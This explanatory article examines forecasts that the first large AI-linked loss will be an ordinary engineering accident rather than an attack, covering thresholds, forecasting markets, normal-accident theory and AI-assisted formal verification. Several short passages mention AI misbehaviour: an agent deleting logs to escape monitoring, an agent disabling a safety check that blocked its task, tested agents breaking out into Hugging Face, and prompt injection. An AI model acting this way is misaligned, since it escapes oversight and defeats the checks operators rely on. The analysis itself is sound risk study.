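# Accidental large-scale failures from AI-written code and AI in control systems

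## What the prediction says and the terms it uses

AI systems write a growing share of the world's software. Some power stations, factories and waterworks also use machine learning, in which software works out rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some forecasters expect the first very costly or deadly event linked to AI to be an ordinary engineering failure in one of these systems, such as a bug in AI-written code or a controller's wrong estimate of the state of a power grid. They expect this to happen before an AI-assisted attack of the same size or a disaster in which an AI system pursues its own goals.

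One version of the prediction, from the research firm Gartner (2026), is that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Wam Voster, an analyst at the firm, listed the likely causes as "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a model that forecasts electricity demand misclassifies normal demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions to protect the grid.

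Other forecasters are less sure that accidents are the most likely source of major AI harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. When asked where a major AI harm event would come from, the two groups most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

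### Three claims in one prediction

The prediction has three parts: the failure will be accidental, it will be large, and it will come before a comparable loss from attack, misuse or misaligned AI. Any of these can turn out false even if the others are true.

"Accidental" means that no person intended the harm and no misaligned AI (a system pursuing aims its makers and users would reject) caused it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides harm similarly. It classes harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems as intentional, and AI failures as unintentional.

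An event can be an accident even if carelessness caused it. Some forecasting questions are narrower. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the forecasting site Metaculus has questions about AI malfunctions that exclude disasters due to human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. An engineer who skips a test is negligent but is also the sort of person Voster had in mind, so a forecast on those questions is not quite a forecast of an engineering accident.

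The line between accidents and misalignment is less clear. An AI agent that deletes a database because someone mislabeled it has caused an accident, while deleting its activity logs to escape monitoring would be misalignment. Reasonable people would disagree about how to classify an agent that switches off a safety check because the check was blocking its assigned task.

The prediction is about whether a large accident comes before a large attack, not how likely an accident is. Someone can put 90% on a large accident by 2035 and still reject the prediction because they expect a large AI-assisted attack in 2028. Forecasters have also estimated the chance of an attack. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether, before 2025, people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack. The community gave it a 1% chance,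 and it did not happen.

A person can accept that these failures will come first and still believe that the gravest danger lies elsewhere. For example, *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, accompanies a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It says that any clear AI disaster people survive to learn from will almost necessarily involve a much dumber system.

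### Four ways AI can be linked to a failure

An AI-linked failure is one in which AI wrote the faulty code, controlled the equipment, operated the system as an agent, or led to the change that broke the system. The examples below are invented.

AI can be involved in a failure as the author of the code. Suppose a coding model writes the calendar routine for a card-payments company, and an engineer reads it, sees nothing wrong and releases it in October. On February 29 the routine rejects every transaction, even though the company may have no AI running in its systems by then.

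AI can cause an accident when it controls equipment. For example, a chemical works might train a controller for its cooling pumps on records from two mild summers. The third summer is hotter than anything in the records, so the controller slows the pumps when it should speed them up, and a reactor overheats. This is a machine-learning controller, which means that its rule for acting was learned from data or simulation rather than written by hand.

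One way such a failure could happen is through an AI agent operating a system. An agent is software that uses AI models to make decisions and then acts on them by itself. For example, a hosting company might tell an agent to delete unused servers. If one server had an out-of-date label but ran ambulance dispatch for three counties, the agent could delete it overnight. A coding agent is an agent that writes, runs and changes code through tools, with few human steps in between.

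AI can contribute to a failure by driving hurried change. For example, an AI tool finds 200 security holes in a router maker's software in one week. Human engineers write the repairs by hand, cut testing from two weeks to a day, and ship an update that knocks the routers offline. AI wrote none of the faulty code and did not operate any system. This is the loosest of the links between AI and a failure, and counting it raises the number of AI-linked failures.

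A single event can involve several of these, though they tend to involve different technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an industrial site as a stack of layers, from sensors and valves at the bottom to office networks at the top. Predictive machine-learning models are typically used in the lower layers, close to the machinery. Large language models, the text-producing AI used in chatbots and coding tools, are typically used in the office layers.

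### Defects, and how they spread

A defect, or bug, is a fault in software that makes it behave wrongly under some condition. Defects can be in settings as well as in code, so a misplaced decimal in a setting can shut down a plant even when the code has no defects.

Engineers distinguish a fault from its consequences, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues divide into errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In the payments example, the fault is a missing rule for leap years, the error is the wrong date that the program then holds in memory, and the failure is the customer's rejected card.

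The fault had no effect between October and the end of February. It was a latent defect, which is a defect that stays harmless until a particular condition triggers it, such as a date, an unusual load, or a combination of sensor readings that no tester thought of.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, but it can also cause an accident. If a program crashes on any message over a certain length, a customer may crash it by chance and a criminal may crash it on purpose. Even if AI wrote the program, only the customer's crash would count toward the prediction.

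One broken program rarely causes a very large loss, but many programs breaking together can. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many systems fail at once because they share a cause. If 1,000 plants each have a 1% chance of shutting down on any given day, ten shut down per day on average. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all 1,000 stop on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If instead all the plants run the same software, and the 1% is the chance that something triggers a defect they share, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 plants stop together on one day in 100, on average, and none stop on the other days.

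The usual defense is a staged rollout, in which the maker sends a change to a few machines first and releases it more widely only if those machines keep working properly. In a guide written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA (2024) advises software makers to pass every change to code or configuration through a series of well-defined phases. ASD's ACSC introduced the guide in *Safe software deployment* (2024) by citing the July 2024 outage, in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

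Staged rollouts work best against defects that cause failures soon after release. One would not have caught the defect in the leap-year routine. If the routine had been released to 1% of machines in October, then 10%, then all of them, it would have appeared to work at each stage and then failed on every machine on the same morning in February.

### A control loop in a power plant

A control system is hardware and software that reads sensors and operates physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, divides the basic control loop into a sensor that takes a measurement, a controller that uses the measurement to compute a command, and an actuator (such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor) that carries out the command.

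Picture a boiler that makes steam for a turbine. The operators want the steam at a pressure of 160 bar, and that target is the set point. A sensor reports the actual pressure. The controller compares the two and sends a command to the actuator, here the fuel valve. A very simple hand-written rule might be:

valve opening (%) = 60 + 2 × (160 − measured pressure)

At 160 bar, the valve is 60% open. If the pressure falls to 157 bar, the rule opens the valve to 66%, so the fire burns hotter and the pressure rises again. At 165 bar, the valve is 50% open. The loop runs continuously, and according to NIST, such loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

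A machine-learning controller would replace that one-line formula with a function learned from data, perhaps using a hundred readings instead of one. This might well save fuel, but an engineer couldn't check the learned function by reading it, as they can with the formula. In its 2025 guidance, CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it.

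Many hazardous plants also have an independent safety layer, a separate device or system that forces a safe state whatever the main controller does. On the boiler, this could be a second pressure sensor with its own simple logic and its own fuel shut-off valve. If the main controller fails and holds the fuel valve wide open, the safety layer cuts the fuel when the pressure reaches 175 bar. The plant loses output, but the boiler is protected. NIST calls the best-known version a safety instrumented system and describes it as "often" independent of the main controls. Some newer designs let the safety system and the main controls communicate, or put both in one device.

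Shutting down a power plant's boiler makes it safe but may harm the people who depend on the electricity. Blackouts could therefore spread even if every plant's safety layer worked perfectly. NIST describes a chain in which a grid operator loses its communications network and can no longer monitor and control equipment. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into blackouts that reach refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

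### How large is large

A large loss means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. These thresholds follow SB 53, a September 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The prediction uses only the numbers from SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition covers just three kinds of conduct by an AI model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. An ordinary bug in AI-written code would fall outside the definition however many people it killed. The definition also refers to property damage or loss, but for judging the prediction, damage has to include the direct cost of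 an outage, such as canceled flights and idle factories, since a software failure may break nothing physical.

Falls in share prices do not count. A reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* pointed out that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed the value of technology stocks by roughly $1 trillion, which nobody would call an accident.

The threshold of 50 people is one of several possible choices. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert opinion, reserves "catastrophic" for harm on a far larger scale. The table compares several thresholds. Its last column divides each monetary threshold by the corresponding casualty threshold to give the implied price per person.

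| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in AGORA | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Major harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, smaller malfunction | at least 100 killed | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | at least 1,000 killed | at least $200 billion | $200 million |
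| Catastrophic harm, MIT | more than 1 million killed | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The dollar values these thresholds imply for a life differ by a factor of 20,000. The organizations probably didn't mean to price a life and picked two numbers that each sounded serious. Still, the difference means that "deaths or dollars" thresholds don't measure a single underlying quantity, and an event can meet one organization's threshold but not another's. For example, a $5 billion outage that killed nobody would be a large loss by SB 53's numbers but would not count in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

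Some question-writers deliberately combine deaths and financial damage into one measure. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that counts each death as $10 million of damage. Under that rule, an accident with 10 deaths and $900 million in losses counts as $1 billion of damage, though it would fall short of both thresholds if deaths and losses were judged separately.

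Separating the cost and death thresholds matters most for the claim that an accident will come before an attack. Software outages can cost a great deal while killing few people, and an accident at a single plant can kill many people while costing much less. An accident could easily be the first to pass $1 billion while an attack is the first to pass 50 deaths. The prediction would then be right about cost but wrong about deaths, which a combined score would hide.

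A catastrophic loss is much larger. It means many thousands of deaths, or the loss of a country's essential services for weeks. The sources use "catastrophic" for very different scales of harm. The threshold is just over 50 casualties in SB 53 and a million deaths in the MIT study, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

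## The case that an ordinary engineering failure will come first

Gartner expects misconfigured AI to shut down infrastructure because, as Wam Voster argues in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), even a model's developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do. Gartner therefore advises operators to keep a human override, test changes first on a "digital twin" (a full simulated copy of the real system), and monitor the live system with a way to undo changes.

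The prediction may still be right, but the announcement includes no probability and no data to support the 2028 date. Gartner also has a commercial reason to prefer a bold date, because it sells advice on this subject. The same announcement advertises a report for its clients and a series of security conferences.

RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, predicts that commercial pressure to rush AI products to market will lead to a major disaster, which could permanently damage public trust in the technology. He compares this to the Hindenburg, the airship whose fire in 1937 ended public interest in airship travel. His examples are a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The update would be an engineering failure, but the breach would be an attack, so his prediction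 only partly supports the case that an accident will come first.

Wooldridge argues that current AI fails in ways people don't expect. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he contrasted language models with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise, reliable answer to a well-defined problem. He stressed that the lecture was not a critique of AI. Current AI systems have no sense of the limits of their knowledge, according to the lecture's abstract, Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). If that is true of a system running a pump or a server, it will have no reliable way to detect when it should hand control to a person.

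After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked why anyone would think the world is ready for human-level AI "if a single bug can take down airlines, banks, retailers, media outlets, and more". He argued that engineers still lack good methods for building complex systems, and that leaving more of the code to generative AI, which he thinks grasps syntax but not meaning, would not fix that.

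The complaint that AI writes bad code has become harder to defend than the same complaint about code in general. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, software developer Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) wrote that calling AI-written code garbage was correct in 2023 but would become impossible to defend in 2026. The case for an accident coming first can hold even if he is right, because it doesn't depend on AI writing worse code than people do.

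### The argument step by step

The argument is that exposure to AI is growing fast, testing lags behind, errors can happen without anyone intending harm, and modern systems are so tightly coupled that some errors will spread before anyone can stop them.

Anthropic's published figures on its Claude models show how fast exposure to AI-written code can grow. Claude wrote less than 10% of the company's code when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production by May 2026. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that the share passed 90% in September. Anthropic disclosed that figure in an October 2026 stock-market filing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers. The 45-fold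 productivity rise in TecStudio's title refers to the amount of code each engineer contributes per day compared with 2024, which is not the same as 45 times as much useful work.

Anthropic sells the tool and employs people who are very good at using it, so its share of AI-written code is probably near the top of the range. Willison reported in January that he wrote less than a tenth of his code by hand, and that many expert programmers he knew did the same. These figures don't show how much AI-written code runs in hospitals or grid control rooms. But a fault in a software company's product can reach both, as CrowdStrike's did.

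An accident requires only that a system with a latent defect keep running. An attack causes a large loss only if someone wants to cause it, has the skill, gets into the system, and stays unnoticed for long enough. AI companies can refuse to help attackers, and police can arrest them, but neither measure prevents accidents caused by latent defects. There are far more chances for an accident than for an attack, but a typical accident does much less harm because nobody is trying to cause damage.

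The claim that testing lags rests partly on arithmetic. If engineers contribute 45 times as much code but spend the same number of hours checking it, a piece of code that used to get 45 minutes of checking would get one minute. Companies can also have AI check code, so how far testing lags depends on how many defects get through, which researchers have measured.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that tight coupling makes accidents unavoidable. He sorted technologies by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and little time to intervene. A nuclear plant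 has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which was a reasonable decision given the information they had. Nobody had planned for this combination of events, and part of the reactor core melted.

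Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. He was also skeptical of adding safety devices, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but thought their interactions were fairly simple. A learned model that forecasts demand and cuts off regions by itself, as in Gartner's example, would make those interactions more complex. It could respond to an unusual pattern of demand in a way no engineer chose, and because the grid is tightly coupled, operators would have little time to work out why.

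The theory fits some AI accidents better than others. Perrow distinguished these tangled accidents from ones in which a single part fails and the damage follows a predictable path. Voster's misplaced decimal is closer to the predictable kind, and so is a faulty update that crashes every machine it reaches. Ordinary precautions such as staged rollouts can prevent many accidents of this kind. Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have run for long periods with few serious accidents. The theory also gives no accident rate, so we can't use it to predict whether the accident will come before the attack.

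### How organizations get used to risk

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, studied why careful people run a dangerous system for years without fixing it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found that gas damaged O-rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analyzed the damage, concluded that there was enough margin, and flew again. They came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

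The shuttle had flown 24 times before, and every crew had come home, but a short run of successes can't rule out a large risk. If each flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models don't follow instructions consistently. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and because "it worked last time," companies relax their guard or drop human oversight.

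Suppose an engineer approves an agent's requests to delete old files, finds the first 200 all correct, and stops reading them. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, 200 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. An agent that deletes 1,000 files a year at that rate would wrongly delete about 15 of them.

Willison describes the problem as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. But Vaughan found that the shuttle's managers had largely followed their procedures while their idea of an acceptable risk shifted. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rules for AI agents could miss the same shift.

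In January 2026 Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. He said that many people, including him, run coding agents "practically as root", meaning with full control of the computer. His prediction is mainly about attacks. He and Rehberger worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A large loss caused that way would count against the view that an accident will come first. But running agents with this much control would also make accidents more likely. Willison says he keeps taking the risk because his computer never gets wiped, and an agent could wipe a computer without an attacker being involved.

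### More changes, fewer errors per change

AI could make every software change safer and still make large accidents more common. Suppose the companies that run a country's essential software make 10 million changes a year, and one change in a billion causes a large loss. The expected number of large losses is:

10 million × (1 ÷ 1 billion) = 0.01 per year

That is about one per century. Now suppose that AI multiplies the number of changes by 45, borrowing Anthropic's figure for code per engineer, and makes each change five times safer:

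450 million × (1 ÷ 5 billion) = 0.09 per year

That is about one large loss every 11 years. The chance of at least one in any five-year period rises from about 5% to about 36%. To keep the overall risk from rising, AI would have to cut the risk of each change by a factor of 45, or about 98%.

The result depends heavily on how many of the extra changes are to essential software. If most of the new code goes into office tools and phone apps, the number of changes to essential software might only double, to 20 million. With the same fivefold improvement in safety, the expected number of large losses falls to 0.004 per year, or one every 250 years, and AI would have made the country safer. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to settle this, because a utility may change its software far more slowly than an AI company does.

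A high accident rate makes an accident likely to come first only if it exceeds the attack rate. If large accidents happen at a steady rate *a* and large attacks at a steady rate *b*, independently of each other, the chance that an accident comes first is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). With 0.09 accidents and 0.03 attacks per year, that chance is 75%. If AI also makes attacks easier and their rate rises to 0.18, the chance falls to 33%.

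### What forecasters' numbers cover

A Metaculus question very close to the prediction is whether an "AI malfunction" will set off a disaster before 2032 that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in damage (in 2021 dollars). The forecast was 80% in late 2025, when the question appeared in a list of related questions on the page by dschwarz and will_aldred. The table compares this forecast with others.

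| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller malfunction (late 2025) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction (late 2025) | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold, AI incident (late 2025) | $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million | end of 2026 | 25% |
| Same Manifold market | same | end of 2028 | 54% |
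| Same Manifold market | same | end of 2030 | 71% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (mid-2026) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | end of 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (mid-2026) | same | end of 2050 | 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, general public (mid-2026) | same | end of 2050 | 35% |

The Manifold figures come from *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market with about 70 traders. An earlier snapshot had 34% for the end of 2026 and the same 71% for the end of 2030, so traders had since lowered their near-term estimate but not their estimate for the decade.

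These questions fit AI agents and controllers better than AI-written code. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the Metaculus malfunction questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. The leap-year failure would probably not count, since it could happen with no AI running. The Manifold market covers an AI's "decisions, actions or output", which includes code, but the post says the AI must also have been involved in the decisions that led to the disaster. So a forecaster could be nearly certain that AI-written code will cause a billion-dollar outage and still bet against all of these questions.

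The forecasts also conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major harm event would happen if it happened at all, and both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying that by the experts' 62% chance of such an event gives roughly 16% by 2031, far below Metaculus's 80% for almost the same period. The institute's question should be easier to satisfy because it counts attacks and needs only 50 deaths, but its financial threshold is 100 times higher. Perhaps the Metaculus forecasters mostly expected an expensive outage with few deaths, or were just more pessimistic.

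Another panel was much more pessimistic than the institute's experts. In Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The risks surely overlap, and some of the 24, such as inequality, do harm gradually rather than in one event. Even so, the gap between 16% and 85% suggests that the answer depends heavily on how a survey divides up the question.

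None of these forecasts gives a probability that the accident comes before the attack. The closest evidence is the institute's ranking of likely sources, which puts infrastructure errors and cyberattacks together at the top, followed by military systems, then transportation accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

### Whether the predictions can fail

The prediction that a large accident will come before a large AI-assisted attack is specific enough to be wrong. Such an attack next month would refute it if no large accident had happened first. The same attack would not refute the warnings from Gartner, Wooldridge, Marcus or Willison, because none of them committed to that order. Voster came closest, but he said only that the next great infrastructure failure "may not" be caused by hackers or natural disasters.

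Gartner's version specifies a place and a date, so it can be proved wrong. However, "by 2028" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. Gartner also didn't say how much infrastructure has to stop, or for how long. A three-hour blackout in one region might fit the wording without coming near $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Someone would also have to show that misconfigured AI was the cause.

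Wooldridge gave no deadline, so a year without a disaster can't prove him wrong, but an attack on an airline would prove him right. Marcus made an argument about fragile software rather than a forecast of an event. If serious outages became rarer over several years in which AI wrote most new code, that would be good evidence against him.

Willison's one-year prediction ends in January 2027, and he admits that he has predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months without seeing one. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents made headlines when they broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. But they were not following instructions that an outsider had hidden in their input, so this was not the attack he had been predicting.

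## The case that something else will come first, or that AI will make failures rarer

A large-scale accident is less likely if AI makes each software change safe enough to offset the growing number of changes. Some computer scientists expect AI to make code far more reliable, because it can prove properties of code that engineers could previously only test.

### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that code has a stated property, in a form that a small, trusted program can check line by line. Testing shows only how the code behaves on the inputs somebody tried.

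For example, an engineer might want to be sure that the boiler rule, which set the valve opening at 60 + 2 × (160 − measured pressure), never gives an opening below 0% or above 100%. A tester could try 50 pressures and find nothing wrong. A proof would start from two facts: the rule gives 100% at 140 bar and 0% at 190 bar, and the opening falls steadily as the pressure rises. Every pressure between 140 and 190 bar must therefore give an opening between 0% and 100%, including pressures that nobody tested.

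Proofs about real programs are much longer. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Verifying it took 20 person-years, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) cites that figure to explain why so few companies have tried formal verification.

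In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. He thinks language models' tendency to make things up matters little here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would take AI-written code over handwritten code "any day" if the AI can prove its code correct.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the largest test of this idea so far. They worked on open-source libraries, which are free, reusable code that many other programs depend on. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't try everything. At a million inputs per second, trying every ten-byte input would take about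 38 billion years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned the fuzz tests into statements to prove, covering 239 test programs across 123 libraries. Claude proved that each program finishes normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

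The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. No team of people would write that much. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

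These guarantees apply only to the parts of each library that the test programs exercise, so the rest of a library may still have bugs. They also assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, running a program that does one thing at a time. According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover parts of a program interfering with each other when they run at once, code loaded from elsewhere as the program starts, or faulty hardware. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that it could not prove safe. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired version and not the older copies that people are still running.

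Other groups soon published similar work. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering one complete Linux program on x86 chips, which are much more common than RISC-V chips. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs of security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. Google's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

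### What a proof can miss

A proof that the software never crashes would not have caught the leap-year fault in the card-payments example, because on February 29 that routine runs, rejects every card and finishes normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such a defect a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work but rarely fails in a way that automated tools can detect. The company tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

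An engineer could instead ask for a proof that the routine accepts every valid card on every date, but somebody has to think of that requirement and write it down correctly.

Suppose an engineer writing the boiler's rule misplaces a decimal point and types 0.2 instead of 2. The opening now ranges only from 64% at 140 bar to 54% at 190 bar. The proof still succeeds because these values are between 0% and 100%, but the controller responds ten times too weakly to a dangerous rise in pressure. Kleppmann's checker would catch a bad proof, but it wouldn't catch this mistake, because the proof is valid but proves the wrong thing.

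AI makes this problem worse when it writes the requirement as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, describe a test in which researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). When the system translated the claim into formal language, it made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any claim can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another test, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored near 100% for correct grammar but about 46% for matching the software.

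Automated screening can catch some empty proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes checking that a proof refers to at least one definition in a separate specification. In the paper's own example of a failure, the check would pass a proof that refers to a definition true of every number, which any program would satisfy.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He points out that even famous verified systems have had bugs. Formal verification therefore looks strongest against crashes and memory errors, and much weaker against the wrong settings and mistaken assumptions that Gartner worries about.

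### Finding old defects before they cause harm

AI can also reduce failures by finding defects that people have missed for years. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. The same model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

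These flaws remain just as harmful until somebody repairs them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft struggling to fix its flaws as fast as AI found them. A hurried repair can also cause an outage. Galois, which specializes in formal verification, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that proving software correct could eventually replace the race to patch it.

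Most of the published counts are of vulnerabilities, because security teams did the searching. Repairing a vulnerability may prevent an accident too, but it mainly stops attackers, so it can raise the chance that the first large loss is an accident. In the earlier example, with 0.09 large accidents and 0.03 large attacks per year, that chance was 75%. If AI made both ten times rarer, the average wait for the first large loss would grow from about 8 years to about 83, but the chance that it was an accident would stay at 75%. If AI made attacks ten times rarer and only halved the number of accidents, that chance would rise to 94%.

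So even if Kleppmann is right about reliability, it doesn't follow that an attack will come first. His view is an argument against expecting a large accident soon.

### Why an attack might come first

Accidents happen wherever something triggers a defect, which is usually somewhere unimportant, while an attacker looks for the place where a failure would do the most damage. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the British computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham contrasted ordinary engineering, which deals with parts that fail by chance, with security engineering, which deals with an opponent who makes things go wrong at the worst possible moment.

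The contrast they draw supports the view that the first large loss will be deliberate, though they were not forecasting AI disasters. Willison comes close to that view, since he expects the disaster with coding agents to come from prompt injection.

Suppose a country's essential systems contain 10,000 latent defects, and ten of them could each cause a large loss. If one defect is triggered at random, the chance of a large loss is 1 in 1,000. An attacker who can find all the defects will choose one of the ten.

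An attacker can also get around defenses that work well against random failures. Suppose a plant's main controller fails on one day in 1,000 and its independent safety layer is out of order on one day in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, both happen on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. An attacker who gets into both systems can disable them at the same time, and can choose a time when the failure would do more harm, such as the coldest night of the winter.

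This argument is stronger if AI gives more people the skill to carry out such an attack. According to SC Media, Anthropic reported in 2025 that suspected Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations. Attackers have also caused very large losses without AI. In 2017 Russia's military released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world, and US officials estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

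The weak point of the argument is that accidents are far more frequent than attacks. If chance triggers 50 of the 10,000 defects each year, the country can expect one large accident every 20 years on average. If an attacker who wants to cause a large loss succeeds once every 30 years on average, a large accident has a 60% chance of coming first, even though an attack is 1,000 times as likely as an accident to be large.

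Few attackers want to cause a large loss. Criminals want a ransom, and a victim who can't recover has little reason to pay. Spies want to stay unnoticed, and Anthropic described the campaign against the 30 organizations as espionage. The people most able to cause a disaster often work for governments that fear retaliation. A war could quickly change these motives, so the attack rate is harder to estimate from past years than the accident rate.

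The July 2026 break-in by AI agents that were being tested doesn't fit either side of this argument, because it was neither an ordinary bug nor a case of someone misusing AI.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Other critics doubt that AI's involvement matters much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods.

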